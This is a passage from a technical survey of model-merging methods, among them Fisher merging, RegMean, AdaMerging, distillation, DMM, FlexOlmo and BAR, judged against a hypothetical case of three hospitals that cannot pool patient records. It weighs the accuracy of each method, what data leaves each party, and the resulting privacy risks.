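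This weakens the case for the simple rules when the combiner has some suitable data, since it could do as well on those image tasks without the parties' models. Fine-tuning still worked better when it started from a merged model. But a combiner that trains on even a few patient records needs permission to have them and is no longer using the weights alone.

### Testing at the hospitals

Someone also has to check the merged model before doctors rely on it. Hospitals A, B and C could do this without sending the combiner any records.

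1. Before training, each hospital sets aside two groups of patients, one for choosing between merged models and one for the final test.
2. The combiner sends out several candidate models, for example with different values of λ.
3. Each hospital runs the candidates on its first group and returns only the scores.
4. The combiner picks a candidate by a rule the hospitals agreed on beforehand.
5. Each hospital tests the chosen model on its second group and reports the result.

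The second group is necessary because the winning candidate may have suited the first group partly by luck.

With task arithmetic, the combiner can send the sum of the task vectors once, with a list of λ values, instead of sending several full models. Each hospital can then compute the candidates itself. If a committee has to approve everything that leaves hospital C, it would need to check two short lists of scores, one for choosing λ and one for the final test.

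The rule for choosing can matter as much as the scores. Suppose two candidates have the following accuracy, in per cent.

| λ | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average weighted by records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 88 | 70 | 87.4 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 87 | 80 | 86.9 |

The weighted average is best at 0.3 because A has six times as many records as C. A rule that protects the worst-served hospital would give 0.5, where A scores two points lower and C scores ten points higher.

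Small test groups make these figures uncertain. If C tests a model on 1,000 patients and it is right for 80 per cent of them, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a one-point difference between two candidates means little. For the rare disease, setting aside 10 per cent of all the records would give about five test cases across the three hospitals. That is too few to tell a good model from a mediocre one, and those cases could no longer be used for training.

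Scores are statistics computed from patients' records, so this procedure shares slightly more information than sending weights once. A few rounded percentages should reveal very little about any individual, but exact scores for thousands of specially designed candidates might reveal more. The hospitals can limit the number of candidates and round the results. A party that has closed or deleted its records can't test candidates locally, so the combiner has to rely on public test data, which may not resemble that party's patients.

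### Different tasks and different patients

Most of these experiments merge models trained for different public tasks, such as recognising cars and reading digits, whereas the three hospitals have the same task and different patients. Chaves and colleagues include a test they call domain generalisation, but in it they also merge models for several image tasks and try the result on another.

Merging might be easier for hospitals, because their models are learning to recognise the same disease and would probably change many weights in the same direction. Any method that adds up the changes would then need a small λ to avoid overshooting. But hospitals A and C may label similar scans differently, whereas a car model and a digit model rarely have to give different answers to the same picture. TIES could then discard C's changes wherever A and B together outweigh them, even if C's patients need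 a different answer.

Paikrao left the final layers out of the merge because each language task had its own set of answers. Hospitals with the same list of diagnoses would want a single final layer, so they would have to merge that too.

The benchmarks may also understate what hospitals lose by not pooling their data. In the image experiments, joint training did slightly worse than the separate models, since pictures of cars do little to help a model recognize digits. A merged model that comes close to joint training has therefore mostly preserved what the separate models had already learned. Hospitals, however, want to pool data so that a model can learn from more cases of a rare disease. Researchers could measure that benefit by taking a public medical dataset that records which hospital made each scan, training one model per hospital, and comparing the merged model with one trained on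 all the scans.

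## Methods that also need statistics, public data or predictions

Researchers often call a merging method "dataless" or "data-free" if the combiner does not need the original training records. Such a method may still need figures computed from those records, unlabelled examples, a public dataset or access to each party's running model. Whether hospitals A, B and C can use it depends on which it needs and who must supply it.

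### Fisher merging

In theory, each party's version of a weight should count in proportion to the curvature of that party's loss. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, estimate the curvature with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small change in a weight. After training, each party runs its records through its model, computes a gradient for each record, squares it and averages the squares. A full Fisher matrix would have an entry for every pair of weights, so Matena and Raffel keep only one importance value per weight. The combiner then computes

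$$w = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i F_i w_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i F_i},$$

where $F_i$ is the importance of the weight to party $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the party's overall share.

In the earlier example, one weight was 0.60 at A, 0.40 at B and 0.90 at C, and averaging by number of records gave 0.57. If the weight's importance is 1 at A, 1 at B and 8 at C, Fisher merging gives

$$\frac{0.6 \times 1 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 1 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 8 \times 0.90}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 8} \approx 0.71.$$

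C now has more influence on this weight, although it has the fewest patients.

Each party sends an importance value along with each weight. For a model with seven billion weights, at two bytes per number, this doubles the upload from 14 to 28 gigabytes.

Matena and Raffel tested Fisher merging on three language tasks, merging five public fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT for each. It clearly beat plain averaging on all three tasks and did about as well as averaging the five models' predictions, while needing a fifth of the computation to run. But all five versions had been trained on the same dataset, which makes merging easier. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 68.3 per cent for Fisher merging and 65.8 per cent for plain averaging on the usual eight image tasks with ViT-B/32. Lu and colleagues' similar shortcut did worse than plain averaging, so the gain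 is not reliable.

How parties estimate the importance values affects the merged model. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) reports that using each record's actual label, instead of labels drawn from the model's own predictions, takes less computation and gives better merging results. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids the extra calculation. Common training software already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients, and merging with those averages worked considerably better than standard Fisher merging. This method could work less well if training had stopped too early. A hospital would have to save the averages when training ends, because they are not part of the finished model.

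### RegMean

*Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) introduced RegMean, which uses the layer-wise formula from the theory of merging. Each party sends its weights and, for every linear layer, the matrix $X_i^\top X_i$. A party can compute all its matrices in one pass through its records, without gradients. The matrix for a layer with $d$ inputs has $d^2$ entries, so for the language models Jin and colleagues had in mind, the matrices together are about as large as the model.

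The combiner shrinks the off-diagonal entries before using the formula, usually by 10 per cent. Without this step, some merged models stopped working.

One of Jin and colleagues' tests resembles the hospitals' situation. For each of eight language tasks, they trained two models on 1,000 examples each, with different mixtures of labels. Average scores were 71.8 for the individual models, 74.2 for plain averaging, and 75.3 for both Fisher merging and RegMean. Merging helped, but the statistics added only about one point over plain averaging. The researchers don't compare these results with joint training.

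The statistics mattered more when the parties' datasets differed more. Jin and colleagues merged five models that recognise emotions in text, each trained on a different dataset, and six models that find names in different kinds of text. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two public language models.

| | Emotions, RoBERTa-Base | Emotions, DeBERTa-Large | Names, RoBERTa-Base | Names, DeBERTa-Large |
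|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 21.3 | 3.0 | 81.6 | 55.4 |
| Fisher merging | 28.3 | 10.9 | 76.8 | 51.0 |
| RegMean | 38.7 | 38.3 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Averaged predictions | 27.2 | 28.9 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| Joint training | 47.8 | 51.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 |

RegMean did much better than plain averaging in three of the four columns, but it was still about 5 to 13 points below joint training.

In the emotion tests, the parties also started with the same weights in the final layer, which turns the model's internal signals into answers. When those starting weights differed, plain averaging of the RoBERTa-Base models scored zero and RegMean scored 32.6. A public model has no final layer for the hospitals' own list of diagnoses, so the hospitals would have to agree on one before training.

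The matrices may no longer be worth sending, because ACTMat estimates them from the weights. In tests by Abdel Hameed and colleagues, ACTMat came close to RegMean or beat it when the parties had fine-tuned whole models. RegMean scored one point higher than ACTMat on T5-Large but almost two points lower on ViT-B/16. On the three versions of OLMo-3-7B, RegMean did no better than plain averaging and scored almost five points below ACTMat. For adapters, using the real matrices scored 0.8 to 3.9 points higher than using ACTMat's estimates on all five models tested.

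### What a matrix can reveal about a few patients

Suppose a party has a single record with the values 3 and 2. It sends

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal shows that the values have magnitudes 3 and 2, and the 6 shows that they have the same sign. If values can't be negative, the matrix reveals the whole record.

With several records, the contributions add up, and in general infinitely many datasets could have produced the same matrix. But if each value has to be 0 or 1, there may be only one possible dataset. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) gives an example with three patients and three yes-or-no fields: a positive Covid-19 test, male sex and a drive-through test. The clinic sends a three-by-three matrix in which the first two diagonal entries are 1 and every other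 entry is 0.

The diagonal shows one positive test, one man and no drive-through tests. The zero in the first row and second column shows that the man did not test positive. The three patients must therefore be a woman who tested positive, and a man and a woman who tested negative. Anyone who knows that a particular man attended the clinic learns his result.

Hanada and colleagues also simulated sites with 2 to 20 patients. An attacker could often reconstruct the records from exact matrices, especially at the smallest sites. Adding random noise made reconstruction much harder, but the noise cancels out only when many sites take part. In a separate simulation with 20 sites, strong noise made the standard errors unreliable, so three hospitals could not rely on noise to protect their records without losing accuracy.

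This attack does not apply directly to RegMean, because most of RegMean's matrices describe signals inside a network, which can take almost any value. C's matrices would also cover 10,000 patients. However, Jin and colleagues warn that the matrices may reveal information about the training data, but did not measure how much. *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025) notes that an exact matrix of this kind does not satisfy differential privacy. It also considers whether an attacker could learn more by combining the matrix with synthetic records made from the same data.

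Statistics for each diagnosis are riskier. In *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026), parties send averages and similar figures for each class instead of models, and the combiner uses them to build a final layer. C's figures for the rare disease would summarise just five people.

Secure aggregation could hide each hospital's contribution. RegMean needs only two totals for each layer, the sum of the matrices $X_i^\top X_i$ and the sum of the products $X_i^\top X_i W_i$. Each hospital could mask its own two terms before sending them, so the combiner would not see that hospital's statistics or weights for those layers. Fisher merging could be protected in the same way. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* uses sums partly for this reason. However, the protection is weak with only three hospitals.

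Neither method can be used if statistics computed from the records are not allowed to leave the hospital. Nor can they be used if a party has deleted its records and kept only the model, unless it had already computed the statistics.

### AdaMerging and unlabelled inputs

Where task arithmetic uses a single λ, AdaMerging learns a separate one for each task vector, or for each layer of each task vector. It does this by running the merged model on unlabelled inputs. Without the right answers it cannot compute the loss, so it uses entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

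$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to answer $c$. If a model gives three diagnoses 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the entropy is 0.39. At 40, 30 and 30 per cent it is 1.09. AdaMerging adjusts the λ values to lower the entropy. In Yang and colleagues' tests on eight image tasks, inputs with low entropy also tended to have low loss, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

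On ViT-B/32, task arithmetic scored 69.1 per cent. Learning one λ for each task vector raised this to 71.1, and learning one for each layer raised it to 80.1, compared with 88.9 for joint training. WUDI-Merging later reached about 85 per cent on the same tasks without any inputs.

A confident model can also be wrong. In a test with artificially damaged pictures, AdaMerging beat task arithmetic on average for every type of damage. But on satellite images with one kind of noise, its accuracy was 30.8 per cent, against 49.1 for task arithmetic. If a hospital's new scanner produced noisy images, AdaMerging might make the model more confident in wrong diagnoses, and nobody would notice without labels.

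The inputs in these experiments were the test images for all eight tasks. For the hospitals, the equivalent would be scans of patients at A, B and C. A scan without a diagnosis is still a patient's record, and sending it to the combiner is the kind of disclosure the hospitals are trying to avoid. Yang and colleagues report that even 0.1 per cent of the test inputs improves the result significantly, but for C that would still mean sending ten patients' scans.

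Hospital A could instead receive all three task vectors and run AdaMerging on its own scans. No patient data would leave A, but A would need a legal basis for using the scans this way, and the merged model would be adjusted only to A's patients. The combiner could also use public scans, if it found some that resembled those of all three hospitals' patients.

### Distillation on public inputs

Distillation also needs input scans, but these can come from outside the hospitals. The combiner averages the three models' outputs on unlabelled public scans and trains a new model, called the student, to reproduce those averages. The three models can differ in size and design because the student learns only from their outputs.

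Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, tested this by dividing the CIFAR-10 photographs among 20 simulated parties. For distillation they used unlabelled photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different categories. After 100 rounds with moderately uneven data, the student model reached 80.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.6 per cent for the best version of federated averaging. With very uneven data, the results were 71.4 and 68.4 per cent. Training on the pooled data reached 86 per cent.

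These gains came from adding distillation to every round of federated learning, but the hospitals may have only one round. *Towards a Larger Model via One-Shot Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Client Models* (2025) describes a single-round method, FedOL, in which the parties keep their models and send only the models' predictions for a public dataset. The method suits phones because the server can train a larger model than any phone could hold. It also needs little traffic, since predictions for 50,000 images with 20 possible answers take up 4 megabytes at four bytes per number.

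The FedOL paper warns that parties with one-sided data give biased predictions, and that the public inputs have no correct labels to check them against. Suppose none of A's patients has a certain tumour. A's model may then confidently label that tumour as something else, and averaging its prediction with C's correct one can produce the wrong answer.

Public scans may also include too few cases of the rare disease. If they came from patients like those at the three hospitals, a set of 10,000 would include about five cases, so the student would have few chances to learn about the disease from the hospitals' models. CIFAR-100 worked for CIFAR-10 because both contain ordinary photographs, but that doesn't guarantee that a student could learn to recognise an unusual tumour from public scans of healthy people.

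Under a strict no-data rule, distillation is still usable, provided suitable public inputs exist.

### DMM and generated inputs

If no suitable public inputs are available, the combiner can use the parties' models to generate artificial ones. One approach is to train a separate generator. Another, called inversion, adjusts an artificial input until the models respond to it in a chosen way. *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs* (2026) uses inversion to combine models. According to the paper, earlier researchers introduced inversion as an attack for reconstructing private inputs.

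*Domain-Adaptive Model Merging Across Disconnected Modes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DMM, a method that uses inversion. It addresses the common tendency of merging methods to give little weight to a model that differs greatly from the others, even though that model may be the only one that has learned something rare.

DMM relies on batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales its inputs and stores their running mean and variance. The combiner takes three steps.

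1. It merges the more similar models by an existing method and pools the stored means and variances. If two parties used the same number of batches and had means of 2 and 4 and variances of 1, the pooled mean is 3 and the pooled variance is 2, because the combined data are more spread out.
2. It adjusts artificial images until the signals they produce in the network match the pooled means and variances.
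3. It trains the merged model to imitate the divergent models on these images, using only those on which the divergent model is confident and the merged model is unsure.

Liu and colleagues split each dataset among ten parties, with increasingly uneven shares of the categories. The table shows accuracy in per cent for CAT Merging, an existing method, with and without DMM. CrisisMMD contains photographs and text about disasters.

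| | Mildly uneven | Very uneven | Extremely uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CAT Merging | 59.2 | 47.7 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with DMM | 65.0 | 55.9 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CAT Merging | 50.2 | 45.5 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-100, with DMM | 53.0 | 48.4 | 45.3 |
| CrisisMMD, CAT Merging | 55.0 | 43.6 | 25.3 |
| CrisisMMD, with DMM | 57.7 | 45.5 | 28.4 |

DMM helped in every case, most on CIFAR-10 with extremely uneven data. In a similar test that added DMM to federated averaging, accuracy on that dataset rose from 36.8 to 53.7 per cent. About 2 points of the gain came from pooling the stored statistics, 11 from training on the generated images and 3 from learning from the divergent models.

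Liu and colleagues do not compare DMM with pooled training. Lin and colleagues' smaller network reached 86 per cent accuracy on pooled CIFAR-10 data, so DMM probably falls well short of pooled training even when the data are only mildly uneven.

The paper calls DMM data-free because the stored means and variances are part of the model file. But each party computed them from its own records, so a strict rule against sharing statistics would rule them out. DMM's way of generating inputs also does not suit most large language models, because their normalisation layers do not store these statistics.

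The paper says that DMM preserves privacy, but it does not test whether the generated images resemble real ones. Images that match averages over thousands of patients should look like a blend of many scans. Resemblance to a real scan is a greater risk if a model learned a category from very few people. An image that C's model confidently assigns to the rare disease could share features with one of C's five patients, particularly if the model has memorised them. The hospitals could compare the generated images with their own scans before anyone else sees them, but anyone who has the weights and stored statistics can generate more images, so the risk would remain.

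### Combining predictions

The hospitals can also keep their models and use them to answer questions about each new patient. This works with models of any design and starting weights, as long as the models all use the same list of possible diagnoses. One hospital could use a neural network and another a simple statistical formula.

Averaging and voting can give different answers. Suppose A and B each put the probability of a tumour at 55 per cent, and C puts it at 5 per cent. The vote is two to one for a tumour, but the average is 38 per cent, which points to no tumour. Averaging accounts for C's confidence, which helps only if that confidence is justified.

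Combining models' predictions can be less accurate than merging the models. In Jin and colleagues' tests, combined predictions were slightly better than RegMean at finding names with DeBERTa-Large, but about 10 points worse at identifying emotions with either language model. The researchers attribute the modest results to poor individual models, which lower the average.

Running every model triples the computing for three hospitals and is impractical with thousands of phones. The service also depends on every hospital's computers. If each hospital is online 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all three are online together 97 per cent of the time. If answers from any two were enough, the service would be available 99.97 per cent of the time, but a patient's result could then depend on which hospital was offline.

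If A asks B and C about 50 new patients a day, it discloses 50 patients' health data a day and needs a legal basis to do so. A hospital that is not allowed to disclose patient records therefore cannot ask about its own patients, even if it can answer questions about other hospitals' patients. A could avoid the disclosure by running copies of all three models itself, but B and C would then have to share their model weights.

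### What each method requires

In this table, a strict no-data rule bars the combiner from receiving the parties' records or statistics computed from them. The combiner may receive weights and predictions and may use public data.

| Method | What leaves the party | Shared start needed? | Usable under a strict no-data rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging with weights alone | Weights | Usually | Yes |
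| Fisher merging | Weights and one importance value per weight | Yes | No |
| RegMean | Weights and one matrix per linear layer | Yes | No |
| AdaMerging | Weights and unlabelled inputs | Yes | Only with public inputs |
| Distillation on public inputs | Weights, or predictions for the public inputs | No | Yes, if suitable inputs exist |
| DMM | Weights and stored means and variances | Yes | No, because of the stored statistics |
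| Combined predictions | Predictions, and each new patient's data | No | Only if new patients' data may be sent to the other parties |

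## Experiments that train the parts separately so that they fit together later

The methods covered so far take the parties' models as they are. Whoever combines the models can also tell the parties beforehand how to train them so that they fit together. FlexOlmo, a language model released in July 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, tests this idea in detail. It keeps each part that learned from a different owner's data whole and picks which parts to use for each piece of text, instead of averaging them.

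### How FlexOlmo works

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. The attention part relates each token to the other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Each layer of FlexOlmo has one shared attention part but several feed-forward networks, called experts, with one from each data owner and one from a public model. A router scores every expert for each token, and the layer combines the outputs of the highest-scoring experts. If two experts are used and score 3 and 2, the standard formula gives their outputs 73 and 27 per cent of the weight.

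Shi and colleagues build the model in four steps.

1. Every owner downloads the same public model, which has seven billion weights.
2. Each owner makes a temporary model with two experts, both copied from the public model. It freezes one copy and the attention parts, and trains the other copy on its own data.
3. Each owner also trains a router vector, a list of numbers that determines its expert's scores. The vector starts as an average over 1,000 of the owner's documents, each of which a public program has converted into a list of numbers representing its content.
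4. The owners send in their experts and vectors. The combiner puts the experts side by side and stacks the vectors to form the router.

The frozen copy keeps the experts compatible. An expert trained alone can drift so far that it no longer works with the others. Each owner therefore trains an expert next to the same frozen copy of the public one, so the new expert learns to complement the public expert and also works reasonably well with the other owners' experts. The owners never have to be online at the same time, and each uploads only once.

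The full model combines the public expert with seven others. It has 37 billion weights but runs only four of the eight experts for each token, which uses 20 billion weights. Each expert must therefore have about 4.25 billion weights, so uploading one means sending about 8.5 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

### The bias term and router tuning

During training, the router compares each owner's expert only with the public expert, so it doesn't learn to choose between different owners' experts. Suppose a token from a mathematical proof scores 2.0 for the public expert, 3.5 for the mathematics expert and 2.4 for the programming expert. The programming expert scores higher than the public one, although it may not help with that token.

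Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number, the bias, to each owner's score. With a bias of −0.5, the mathematics expert still has the highest score, 3.0, but the programming expert's score drops to 1.9, below the public expert's. The bias also applies during training, so an expert's score before the bias is added must exceed the public expert's by a margin, and the expert specializes in text typical of its owner's data.

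The combiner can also tune the router after assembling the model. For this, each owner trains a small classifier to tell its own documents from public ones, then uses it to pick the public documents most like its own. The combiner tunes the router vectors on these documents and other public text, without changing the experts. In the experiments, the selected documents amounted to far less than 1 per cent of the size of each private dataset.

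Even so, the router may not be very good. *DistMoE* (2026), which uses the same first training stage to teach models to follow instructions, reports that the resulting routers fall short of the best possible ones. It suggests this is partly because the public expert's router vector never trains on public data.

### Results with four datasets

Shi and colleagues first combined the public expert with experts for mathematics, programming and educational text. They tested the combined model on 24 tasks in eight groups and averaged the group scores.

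In the strongest baseline, each owner trains a complete model, and the combiner averages all the models' next-token predictions. It gives more weight to the models that best predict the text of the question, so the answer to a mathematics question comes mostly from the mathematics model.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics expert with the public expert's frozen parts removed | — | — | — |
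| Plain averaging of weights | 39.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Averaging of outputs | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo without training to coordinate | 38.8 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Unrestricted training, equal compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Unrestricted training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

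Shi and colleagues give no scores for a FlexOlmo expert running without the public expert, so those entries are dashes. They did train a complete model on the mathematics data alone, and it averaged 42.5.

Training the experts to coordinate matters most. Without it, the average score falls to 38.8, lower than the score from simply averaging the weights. In the version without router tuning, removing the bias lowers the average score by about one point, and also initializing the router vectors randomly lowers it by another 1.4.

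About two-thirds of FlexOlmo's gain over the public model comes from mathematics and programming, where the public model was very weak. On the multiple-choice group, FlexOlmo scored 71.0 and the public model scored 68.4. The method therefore works best when an owner has data on a subject where the public model performs very poorly.

Two other methods did worse than averaging outputs. Sending each question to a single model scored 40.0 or 40.8, depending on which language model sorted the questions. BTX, an earlier method for building a mixture of experts from separately trained models, scored 40.0. But BTX normally trains the assembled model on everyone's data, and here it could use only public text.

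### FlexOlmo and unrestricted training

Shi and colleagues point out that FlexOlmo scored 47.8, against 46.3 for a mixture of experts trained without data restrictions using the same compute. But the unrestricted model was trained on only half the data in that comparison, because training all its experts together takes about twice as much compute per token. With all the data and twice the compute, it scored 51.5. FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of that version's gain over the public model.

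The right comparison depends on whether data or computing power is scarce. A company with plenty of data and a fixed computing budget might prefer FlexOlmo even if it could pool data. Hospitals A, B and C have few cases of a rare disease and would not want to leave half their data unused, so the relevant figure for them is 51.5. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) describes the model as very close to one trained on all the data. That overstates the closeness for programming, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the unrestricted model scored 27.0.

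These tests used only 100 examples per subtask, so the 1.5-point lead at equal compute is less certain than the larger differences. Shi and colleagues then added four more experts to make the full model, with eight datasets, and tested it on 1,000 examples per subtask. FlexOlmo scored 52.4 on average, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for averaging the outputs of the best two models for each question. The researchers did not train an unrestricted model on all eight datasets for comparison.

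In another FlexOlmo experiment, researchers added mathematics and programming experts to a stronger public model. The resulting model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a standard model with the same starting point and training compute. But FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much compute to answer a question.

FlexOlmo also needs 74 gigabytes of memory to hold all 37 billion weights. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces full experts with low-rank ones, which store each change compactly, as LoRA adapters do. It derives them from the finished FlexOlmo model without more training, and reports equal or better scores on most benchmarks with a third of the memory.

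### The 41 per cent claim

The FlexOlmo paper's headline result is an average relative improvement of 41 per cent over the public model, but its tables show smaller gains of 30 per cent (from 36.9 to 47.8) and 24 per cent (from 42.4 to 52.4).

Shi and colleagues give no formula for the 41 per cent, and other obvious calculations do not produce it. Weighting every task equally, instead of every group, gives about 19 per cent for four datasets and 17 per cent for eight. Averaging the relative gains of the eight groups in the smaller experiment gives 279 per cent, because the programming score rose from 1.0 to 17.3. The other headline figure, a 10.1 per cent improvement over earlier merging methods, matches the tables, since 47.8 is 10.1 per cent more than 43.4. Until someone explains the 41 per cent, 24 to 30 per cent is the safer estimate.

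### Simulated private data

Shi and colleagues assembled the seven "closed" datasets from available text: news, creative writing, program code, academic papers, educational documents, mathematics and Reddit posts. Some of this text resembles data that owners now restrict, but none of it came from confidential records, so the experiments did not test the method on data such as patient files or bank records.

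The researchers also prepared the Reddit data in ways that a real owner might not. They found suitable forums using questions adapted from MMLU, a well-known knowledge test that was one of the benchmarks, and had another language model rewrite the posts as exam questions. This probably had little effect on the results, since the Reddit model scored only 56.1 on MMLU, compared with 55.9 for the public model.

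A bigger problem for the hospitals is that these datasets cover different subjects. The classifiers could tell each one from public text with more than 95 per cent accuracy, which makes routing easier. Scans or reports from three hospitals would look much more alike. The router might distinguish them by the scanner or the house style, and then send a scan or report from a patient with a rare disease to the wrong hospital's expert.

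The datasets were also very large. The smallest, Reddit, had 9.9 billion tokens, and each owner trained for 50 billion tokens, repeating its data if necessary. If each of hospital C's 10,000 records contained 2,000 tokens, C would have 20 million tokens, about one five-hundredth of the Reddit data. These experiments don't show whether an expert with over four billion weights could learn anything general from so little text without memorising it.

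Training would be expensive for a hospital too. Training the public model on a trillion tokens took three days on 512 high-end chips. At that rate, 50 billion tokens would take eight such chips nearly ten days, not counting the extra computation needed to run two experts.

Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open language models for Danish, based its own architecture on FlexOlmo.

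### What leaves each owner

A strict ban on sharing statistics would rule out the standard method, because the router vector starts as an average over the owner's documents. An owner could start from random numbers instead, but the model would be somewhat less accurate. Optional tuning also discloses what the owner's files are about, through a list of public documents that resemble them.

*MetaMoE* (2026) argues that FlexOlmo gives an attacker the exact average of the private documents' numerical representations. This slightly overstates the problem, because the average is only the starting value of a vector that the owner trains further before sending it. Still, the fewer documents there are, the more each one influences that average.

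MetaMoE addresses this by mixing public documents into the average. If one number in the private average is 0.8, the corresponding public number is 0.2, and there are 1,000 documents of each kind, the owner sends 0.5. According to the paper, nobody can recover the private average without knowing the number of private documents. Anyone who knows that number can calculate 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. A hospital might reveal it by publishing its patient numbers.

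The experts themselves also carry information, and Shi and colleagues' own extraction test recovered a small fraction of the training documents.

### Removing an owner

If an owner withdraws, the combiner deletes that owner's expert and router vector, and the remaining model works without further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. A company can also offer different versions to different users, for example by switching off an expert whose data licence forbids commercial use.

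Shi and colleagues say that removal is complete, which follows from the design if the owner's data affected only its own expert and vector. Router tuning weakens the guarantee because it adjusts all the vectors together, using public documents that the departing owner helped choose. To be safe, the combiner could go back to the untuned vectors and repeat the tuning without that owner's documents.

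Ai2 says owners can deactivate their data at any time, but, as with any merged model, this does not affect copies that others have already downloaded. Deleting an expert also removes a whole hospital's contribution, so an erasure request from one patient would still require retraining hospital C's expert.

### Extending the method to later stages of training

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting ordinary text. Language models then usually go through post-training, where they learn to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse dangerous requests. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended FlexOlmo's approach to post-training with a method called BAR.

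The researchers found that freezing everything except the experts no longer works. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3 on tool use, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool training. When they also trained the parts that read and write tokens, the expert scored 46.4, probably because tools require special tokens that the original model had never used. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model with frozen shared parts did not improve. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the model at each stage, then averages the shared parts when it combines the experts.

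The team started from a post-trained model with seven billion weights and added experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. The overall score below averages seven categories of ability. Mid-training is an extra stage of training on large amounts of specialised text before post-training.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Programming | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 |
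| Weight averaging, with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Weight averaging, without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 42.6 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 |
| Retraining on all the data, without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Retraining on all the data, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 |

BAR came within 1.4 points of full retraining, but its chat score fell well below the starting model's. It is also much larger, with five experts. It scored 48.2 with four of them active but only 36.8 with three.

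The collapse of weight averaging to 6.5 fits the theory that the merge gap grows with the distance between models, because mid-training moves the weights a long way. The three versions of OLMo-3-7B that merged almost without loss in Abdel Hameed and colleagues' tests had presumably stayed closer together.

BAR makes it easy to update one skill. Replacing the programming expert with a better one raised the programming score by 16.5 points and left the other categories almost unchanged, apart from a small gain in chat. But Morrison and colleagues designed BAR for a developer who has all the data and wants to avoid retraining everything.

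After combining the experts, BAR trains the router on 5 per cent of the instruction data from every domain. Hospitals that cannot share records could not do this, though they might try using public data instead. BAR's averaged attention parts also contain changes from several experts, so deleting one expert no longer removes everything the model learned from that expert's data. Whoever combines the models would have to average the shared parts again without that expert's version and probably retrain the router.

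Training each expert on general instruction data as well as its own is one part of the recipe that does suit separate owners, because general data of this kind is publicly available and every owner could add the same set. Adding it raised the mathematics expert's score from 15.7 to 40.9 on chat and from 25.8 to 36.8 overall, and its mathematics score improved too.

### Models trained on mixtures merge better

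A mixture of experts avoids averaging most of the weights, but it needs more memory than a single merged model. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training the models differently could make ordinary weight averaging work better.

One team fine-tuned a public model with four billion weights on 10,000 mathematics examples, and a second copy on 10,000 programming examples. As the programming model's share of the merge increased, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85 per cent to below 50. No merge matched both original models in their own subjects. The team then trained two new models on 10,000 examples each, with 70 per cent from one subject and 30 per cent from the other. Merges of these models did well on both subjects over a wide range of proportions.

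The difference was even clearer for styles of answering. One model had learned to answer briefly and another to reason at length first. A merge of these two specialists tended to answer in one style, whichever style the user asked for. A merge of models trained on 70/30 mixtures could still switch between styles.

A rough calculation shows why mixing helps. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the changes in the weights from training on each subject alone, and suppose that training on a mixture produces the same mixture of changes. The distance between the two mixed models is then

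$$(0.7\,\Delta_1 + 0.3\,\Delta_2) - (0.3\,\Delta_1 + 0.7\,\Delta_2) = 0.4\,(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2).$$

The models are 0.4 times as far apart, and because the merge gap grows with the square of the distance, it shrinks to about 16 per cent of its former size. Part of this improvement arises simply because less specialised models have less to lose in a merge, so the merged models' high scores on both subjects are better evidence than the smaller gap.

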